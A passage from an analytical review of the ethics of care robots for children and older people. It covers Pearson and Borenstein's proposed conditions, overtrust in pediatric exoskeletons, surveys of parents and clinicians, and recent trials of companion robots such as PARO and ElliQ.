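Pearson and Borenstein did not defend every use of robots with children. Their 2011 paper contains five main conditions, though they did not set them out as a list:

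- A human caregiver should stay close at hand, to notice if the robot upsets the child and decide what to do.
- A robot should not be the only one who feeds and holds an infant.
- The robot should leave the child something to do. If a ball is just out of reach, fetching it at once may deprive the child of a problem worth solving, but too much frustration is also bad.
- If a child kicks the robot, it may respond by refusing to play for a while. It must never harm the child, as a mistreated dog or cat might.
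- Designers and users should avoid morally problematic deception and manipulation.

The condition about infants is too weak, because a parent who fed the baby once a week would meet it. Sharkey and Sharkey thought that everyday care such as feeding, bathing and changing helps build the bond between child and caregiver. That is a reason to leave most of this care to people.

Supervision also has a drawback, since an adult who has to watch a child play with a robot gets no rest. And the girl who built the wall was happy because she did not need anyone else. The sensible reading is that the adult should stay within earshot but need not join in. A parent could then cook or sit down but not leave the house, so a robot that does laundry would free more of the parent's time than a robot playmate.

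### From attachment to exploitation

In 2013, Borenstein and Pearson published a paper devoted to children's emotional development in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Pearson listed it in the bibliography of *Child-Robot Interaction*, an article she wrote alone for *American Scientist* in 2020. She wrote there that a child's attachment to a robot is not usually a problem in itself. She was more worried about companies that exploit it.

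A company could use a robot that a child loves to extract private information, or to persuade the child to buy software upgrades. Pearson noted that children had already spent hundreds of dollars on in-game purchases through Facebook without their parents' permission, even with no friend encouraging them. Toy makers had also been careless with what children told their toys. In 2017 hackers were able to access two million voice recordings from CloudPets, a line of internet-connected toys.

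Children cannot give informed consent to any of this, and Pearson doubted that parents' consent adequately protects them, since many parents do not understand what a connected toy can do. She wanted companies to explain what their robots record and who can access it, and she called for federal regulations and industry standards.

This improves on the 2011 paper, which relied mostly on the good sense of parents and designers. Parents can limit how long a child spends with a robot, but they cannot check what the manufacturer does with the recordings. *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) also treats protecting children who bond with robots as a shared responsibility.

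However, Pearson went too far in suggesting that attachments to robots appear to be no worse than attachments to toys. A child makes up her teddy bear's answers herself, whereas a robot's answers come from a company, which makes her attachment worth exploiting. So the strength of the attachment still matters, even if the company's conduct is the main wrong.

Pearson also saw a possible benefit in children confiding in robots. She cited a 2016 study by Cindy Bethel and colleagues, who found that children told a robot about bullying more readily than they told a human interviewer. Passing such reports to a trusted adult could protect a child, but it would also betray the child's confidence. The Sharkeys had raised a harder version of this problem, in which a child complains to the robot about her parents and the robot tells them.

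### Should a child's robot look human?

In their 2014 paper on robots' appearance, Pearson and Borenstein cited Masahiro Mori's essay on the uncanny valley, the idea that robots become more appealing as they grow more humanlike, until they are almost human and suddenly seem eerie.

A humanlike robot might put children off by seeming eerie, but one that they like also carries a risk. According to *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, the more a robot resembles a person, the more easily children attribute mental states to it. A humanlike appearance therefore encourages the mistaken beliefs that worry the Sharkeys. The Austrian robot gave a child her first chance to play alone without looking anything like a person, so designers should have a specific reason to add a face, such as helping children practice social skills.

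A robot's gender can also shape what a child expects of men and women. If every robot that comforts or feeds children has a woman's voice, children may conclude that such work belongs to women. Pearson and Borenstein cited Jennifer Robertson's work on "robo-sexism" in Japan and an experiment on whether a robot's gender affects its power to persuade. They thought these questions could also help people examine institutions and habits they already accept. For example, if customers prefer a nanny robot with a female voice, they may already think of child care as women's work.

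Designers may not be able to avoid the problem by leaving gender out, since families can add it themselves. In an online review that Sharkey and Sharkey collected, a parent wrote that her son called his Hello Kitty robot "Kitty Mommy", though the researchers could not confirm that such reviews were genuine.

### Can a robot teach kindness?

In their 2021 chapter, Pearson and Borenstein returned to an idea they had raised in 2011, that robots could help children develop virtues. Their main evidence then was a study by Kahn and colleagues in which eighty preschool children played with AIBO, a robotic dog, and with a stuffed dog. When asked, the children described the two in much the same way, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times.

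In 2011 Pearson and Borenstein hypothesized that the children thought the robot deserved some respect, but acknowledged that the children might simply have been more afraid of it. Kahn and colleagues also recorded more apprehensive behavior toward AIBO, which suggests that fear was at least part of the reason. Not every child is gentle with robots. Turkle describes a six-year-old, Edward, who told Kismet to shut up and stuffed objects into its mouth.

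In American Scientist, Pearson describes Shelly, a robotic tortoise built by Korean researchers. It lights up and moves its limbs when a child pets it gently, and withdraws into its shell for a short time if a child hits it too hard. This is very close to the mild discipline that Pearson and Borenstein proposed in 2011. But it could work badly for the children they cared most about. A child with cerebral palsy may hit the tortoise without meaning to, and its withdrawal would then punish the child for the impairment.

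Robots may also influence children more than adults. The 2021 chapter cites an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues in which children gave in to pressure from a group of robots while adults resisted it. This influence is as useful to a company that wants a robot to encourage spending as it is to someone who wants one to encourage sharing.

*Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* discusses a deeper objection from Robert Sparrow. He thinks that cruelty to a robot can show a cruel character, but that kindness to a robot is not a virtue, because kindness aims at the welfare of a being that can benefit from it. If he is right, a child's gentleness with Shelly does not count as kindness.

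The 2022 article answers that children are still acquiring virtues, partly through play. They practice affection and moral reasoning on imaginary friends and on toys they treat as people, and a robot could serve the same purpose as long as its designers do not make it return affection like a true friend. This is a good answer to Sparrow if the practice carries over to living beings. To find out, researchers would have to follow children who have learned to be gentle with a robot and see how they treat their pets and siblings.

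## From 2017 to 2026: surveys on trust, and robots in real use

Borenstein and Pearson left safety out of their 2010 discussion. Borenstein later took up one part of it with two roboticists, Ayanna Howard of Georgia Tech and Alan Wagner of Pennsylvania State University. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, warned that children, parents and clinicians may trust a robot to do more than it can. They called this overtrust and described two forms of it:

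- A person accepts a risk because they believe the robot can do something that it cannot.
- A person accepts too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it.

Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, give an example of each form. Parents let their child climb a jungle gym in a robotic exoskeleton because they wrongly think it will protect the child from a fall. A patient overexerts herself because the device seems to have restored a lost ability. The two forms overlap, since the parents also expect the robot to reduce a risk. In both, trust exceeds what the robot can do, so researchers must measure the robot's performance as well as people's trust to demonstrate overtrust.

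The most striking evidence in the 2017 chapter is an experiment by Robinette and colleagues. A mobile robot led people to a meeting room, sometimes after a detour to the wrong room. When an emergency evacuation followed, people went where the robot led them, even if it had guided them badly before. Many said that it must know more than they did, or that it could not fail. In earlier tests in a virtual environment, most people who saw the robot make a mistake had stopped following it. Virtual tests may therefore underestimate how much people will trust a real robot.

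The chapter also reports that a robot could win back people's trust with an apology or a promise, even one shown only as text on a screen. This matters for companion robots because moving eyes and a humanlike voice also encourage people to believe that a robot has their interests at heart.

The danger is greater at home, where nobody can enforce a rule that a parent stay in the room during therapy, as a hospital can. The Japanese company Cyberdyne was already renting out its HAL exoskeleton and promoting it for disabled children to use at home. Borenstein and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect parents to watch constantly. That weakens one of Pearson and Borenstein's conditions from 2011, that a human caregiver should stay nearby.

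### Remedies and their costs

The mildest remedy for overtrust is a warning, such as a flashing light, a spoken message or a vibration. It has to suit the child's abilities. Borenstein and colleagues doubted that warnings alone would be enough. A robot could also be designed to keep the user's attention by working only if the user presses a button from time to time, but this would exclude some children who cannot use their hands.

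A stricter design would let the robot work only when the main caregiver is nearby or has given permission. This enforces supervision, but as with supervised play, the parent gets less rest and the child less independence.

With adjustable autonomy, a parent could choose to receive fewer notices once the robot seems reliable. But according to the chapter's account of overtrust, people tend to discount the possibility that a reliable machine will fail, so the notices would become rarer just as the parent became less watchful.

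Early research on automation found that occasional mistakes keep users alert, so the chapter considers robots that sometimes fail on purpose. Its example is a child in an exoskeleton who wants to climb a ladder. A failure before the climb may prevent a fall, but a failure halfway up will almost certainly cause one. Even a well-timed failure would mislead the family about whether the machine works. If the device openly refused to climb, it would protect the child equally well without deceiving anyone.

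Refusal is the most extreme remedy in the chapter because it takes the decision away from the child. The authors leave open when a young patient's choice should outweigh her safety. On the capabilities approach, the child loses little from a refusal if the device cannot do the task anyway, since she never had a real opportunity to do it. She loses much more if the robot forbids something she could manage with some risk.

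### The survey of parents

In January 2017 Borenstein, Wagner and Howard surveyed parents of children with movement disabilities about exoskeletons. At the time these devices could help only with slow walking under controlled conditions, and one manufacturer, Ekso Bionics, warned customers not to use its device for sports or on stairs. The researchers thanked Pearson and two other people for reviewing a draft of the survey.

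The main question was how much parents would trust their child to handle a risky situation, "such as climbing stairs," while wearing an exoskeleton. Of the 97 parents, about 53% would typically trust the child and 9% would completely, which gives the article's headline figure of about 62%. Another 22% had some concern but would still trust the child, and the remaining 16% or so were somewhat or very concerned.

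Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this question is about trust in the child. A parent could trust a sensible ten-year-old to be careful on the stairs without thinking that the exoskeleton makes stairs any safer. They nevertheless suggest that parents may accept greater risks for the child and machine together than for the child alone. But they did not ask the same parents how far they trusted the child without the device, so the survey cannot show this.

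They also asked which activities the child would try in an exoskeleton. Parents chose walking 83 times, running 59 times, climbing 27 times and jumping 16 times. The authors point out that 102 of the 185 choices, or 55%, were activities that the device was not designed for or that would put the child at serious risk. But a parent who expects a child to try running may be worried about it, so these answers are not evidence of trust either.

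The sample is another weakness. The authors recruited through Facebook groups and had enough answers within two days. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, and about 66% had a master's or another advanced degree. 75% said their child had already used a robotic exoskeleton, even though the devices were expensive. When the team later surveyed clinicians who treat children with movement disabilities, only about 26% worked with any child who used one. Either the Facebook groups attracted very unusual families, or some respondents misunderstood the question or were not the parents they said they were. The authors also could not rule out that some people had answered more than once. The 62% figure is therefore a reason to investigate overtrust but a poor estimate of how common it is.

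### The survey of clinicians

The team asked 78 clinicians similar questions in late 2017. On a five-point scale, where a higher score means more trust, the clinicians averaged 2.4 and the parents 3.5. But parents rated their own child in a risky situation, whereas clinicians rated how safely "a child" would use the device outside the clinic. A parent who knows her son is careful can reasonably give a higher score than a clinician who has to consider children in general.

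Splitting each group by experience shows where the difference comes from:

| Group | Mean trust, with experience of exoskeletons | Mean trust, without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 3.77 (72 people) | 2.85 (24 people) |
| Clinicians | 2.50 (20 people) | 2.33 (58 people) |

Parents and clinicians without experience did not differ significantly. Most of the gap comes from the 72 parents who said their child had used an exoskeleton, the group whose size is hard to explain. Experience may have made these parents complacent, as the 2017 chapter would predict, or they may have watched their child manage well. Accident records could help decide between these explanations, but neither survey collected any. Without them, it is unclear whether the parents were too trusting or the clinicians too cautious.

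The surveys are more useful to designers because they show that even experts may choose a safety feature that causes the injury it is meant to prevent. About 36% of the clinicians thought an exoskeleton should stop working in a risky situation, compared with 14% of the parents. But 62% of the clinicians also expected children to try to climb while wearing one, and Borenstein and colleagues had warned that a child could be seriously hurt if the device stopped in response.

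An exoskeleton does not talk or seem to care, so these results bear on physical safety and supervision, and hardly at all on deception or attachment. Helmi, Sloane and colleagues, who wrote *Clinician Perspectives on Autonomy and Trust in Robots for Pediatric Interventions*, have a robot closer to those in the early papers. Their GoBot encourages children with motor disabilities to move. In 2022 they interviewed 11 clinicians, only three of whom had worked with robots. Five of the 11 would trust a robot they operated remotely, but only two would trust a fully automatic one. All 11 would feel more comfortable with a parent in the room. This supports the condition that a caregiver stay close by, although the clinicians were describing therapy sessions, which parents usually attend anyway.

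### Robot pets and talking companions for older people

The recent studies below test claims that Borenstein and Pearson made earlier. Borenstein is not an author of any of them, so they do not show what he thinks now.

The broadest test is Kim and Jeon's (2026) *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a review of 34 randomized trials with 2,476 older people and children. They combined the results for seven kinds of outcome. Only one effect was statistically significant, a reduction of 0.44 standard deviations in neuropsychiatric symptoms such as anxiety and apathy (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). That estimate was based on six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it no longer significant. The estimates for quality of life (0.15 standard deviations) and depression (0.20) also favored robots but could easily be due to chance.

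Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet justify routine use, and that robots should supplement human care, with a person guiding the session. This fits Pearson and Borenstein's assumption that human caregivers would remain present. The trials give little support to their hopes that robots would benefit users, but the margins of error are too wide to show that robots fail. Most of the trials' outcomes were symptoms or test scores, and none of the seven measured whether people had more opportunities to choose from or received fewer visits, so they leave much of the capabilities test untried.

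In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) placed the robotic seal on a table in the common rooms of Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Residents played with it for an hour, once or three times a week, for a month. Staff helped them reach it but otherwise did not get involved. Among the 85 residents in the analysis, the burden that caregivers reported fell by 3.3 points more in the homes with three weekly sessions than in those with one. Residents' symptoms did not differ significantly.

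The result is relevant to Borenstein and Pearson's claim that robots can relieve caregivers, but it is weak evidence. Every home had Paro, so the trial cannot show whether having it is better than having no robot. The trial ended early because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the care workers who scored the burden knew how often the robot was used. Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, co-wrote the paper.

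Another trial, from 2025, complicates the dispute about deception. Murayama and Takase, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, lent a small talking robot called BOCCO emo to lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Their average age was 82. After four weeks, loneliness had fallen by 3.7 points among the 34 people with the robot and by 0.6 among the 34 without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. The difference of 3.1 points is statistically significant, but less than half the 7 points the researchers had treated as meaningful when planning the trial.

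Human operators wrote the robot's personal replies, working in shifts around the clock, and relatives could also send messages through it. Sparrow and Sparrow object that a robot cannot care about anyone, but in this trial the replies came from people, who could. The trial therefore gives little evidence on whether a machine's own company relieves loneliness. It supports using robots to connect people, a use to which the Sparrows' argument largely does not apply. *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*, a 2025 study of video calls in care homes, similarly reports that staff saw residents with dementia enjoy seeing their families through a robot. In the Tokyo trial, however, contact with friends and relatives did not change significantly.

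ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, holds conversations itself with the help of large language models. It stands on a table next to a touch screen and looks like a desk lamp, deliberately without a face. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, examined the company's code of ethics and related documents. Several of the code's rules address problems that Borenstein, Pearson and their critics had raised:

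- On deception, ElliQ must never present itself as human, and it reminds users who seem confused that it is a robot.
- On isolation, it should encourage contact with other people and limit how often it starts a conversation.
- On exploitation, the company promises not to use the relationship to sell more products, and to share data only with the user's specific permission.
- On control, a goal that a caregiver suggests takes effect only if the user agrees. Health professionals can set some goals, such as medication instructions.

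These rules describe what the company intends. The study did not check how ElliQ behaves or what happens to its users, and two of its seven authors work for the company, one as chief executive. A limit on conversations also means little without a number. Small (2026) writes in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* that ElliQ talks to its users 30 times a day. According to the code, users often trust and follow ElliQ's unprompted recommendations. That trust is useful when ElliQ suggests phoning a friend, but it could become overtrust when the robot gives advice on health.

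Small also repeats a claim that ElliQ reduced loneliness by 95% among New Yorkers who used it for at least 30 days. According to ElliQ's blog, the survey covered only people who had used the robot for that long, so it left out anyone who gave up sooner. In another user survey, run mainly by the company, 56% reported more connection with other people. Elizabeth Broadbent, who co-authored that research, told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that a randomized trial should come next. In 2026, without waiting for such a trial to settle the question, Washington State began paying for ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

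### Do robots cut staff or free their time?

Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that nursing homes would use robots to employ fewer people, but evidence from Japan now suggests the opposite. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* (2026) describes a study of about 860 nursing homes, based on data from 2017. Homes that choose to buy robots may differ from other homes, so the researchers used regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate the effect of adopting them. They estimated that adoption increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, and made it easier to keep staff. This method works only if the subsidies affected staffing through robots alone, and regions with generous subsidies may also have helped their nursing homes to recruit.

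All of the growth was in nonregular jobs, which are often part-time. A home can therefore have more employees without offering more hours of care, and residents may have to get used to more caregivers. *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3% in a smaller Japanese study, even though employment rose overall.

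That smaller study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, comes closest to showing where the saved time goes. It found that when robots took over tasks, care workers put more effort into work that needs a "human touch". Homes with robots also restrained residents less and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when someone lies too long in one position. For the earlier example of a resident with ten hours of contact a week, this suggests that staff spend some of the saved time with residents, but it doesn't show how much. The study covered 265 homes, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee*, and the link with staffing was mainly due to monitoring robots, so we learn less from it about robots that wash, feed or talk to people.

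*The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics* cites evidence that robots used to move residents increased staff workload, and that care homes stopped using entertainment robots because the robots became boring.

These findings refute the idea that robots must lead to job cuts, but Japan is a favorable case. Its nursing homes are short of workers, so managers have little reason to dismiss them, whereas the Sparrows were writing about homes that struggle to pay their staff. Their prediction could still come true where applicants are plentiful and budgets are tight, and a rule that protects staff hours would still be worth having there. Emmer De Albuquerque Green reports in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?* that care workers fear job losses, heavier workloads and unpaid hours of training.

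### Children, hospitals and companies

Recent work with children comes mostly from hospitals and therapy. Kabacińska, Teng and Robillard, in *Social Robot Interactions in a Pediatric Hospital Setting* (2025), found that parents, children and health workers liked the idea of social robots, provided that developers dealt with their concerns. The trials in Kim and Jeon's review are inconclusive about whether robots benefit children. Children who had a robot with them while staff inserted an intravenous line showed somewhat less distress. But when an experiment put healthy children under social stress, good mood declined more in those with a robot than in those without one. Five small trials, with 151 autistic children in total, tested whether robots improved social skills. The average effect was 0.45, but the margin of error ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so Pearson and Borenstein's hope that children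 could learn give and take from a robot remains unproven.

Leoste, Rakić and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction in Pediatric Healthcare*, observed 675 visitors at Tallinn Children's Hospital. Only 3.1% engaged with the robot when it stood alone, compared with 22.6% when there were posters and 38.1% when staff helped. Engagement does not necessarily mean benefit, and other differences between the phases of the study may explain part of the increase. Still, the result suggests a practical reason, besides safety, to keep an adult nearby. It also means a hospital has to commit staff time to get much use from the robot.

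Hospital studies cannot show what happens when a child lives with a robot that a company controls. The maker of Moxie, a talking companion robot for children, closed in 2024. A robot that relies on company servers can stop working if its maker closes, and a child who is attached to it will lose it however careful her parents have been. The conditions Pearson and Borenstein proposed in 2011 do not cover this risk. Regulators could require companies to plan for closure, for example by releasing the software that keeps the robot running.

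Even some of the older questions remain legally unsettled. In *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, Huntington (2026) asks what counts as child neglect when a parent leaves caretaking to an AI companion, a question the Sharkeys had already raised, and how standards for neglect of older people should change as robotic caregivers spread. Huntington also asks whether therapy bots should have to report abuse that a child confides to them. Such a duty would legally require the betrayal of confidences that worried Pearson.

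Huntington also worries about inequality, because wealthy families may keep their human teachers and therapists while poorer children get only the AI version. Pearson and Borenstein defended robots as one more option for families, but a robot doesn't give a child more choice if it is the only thing offered.
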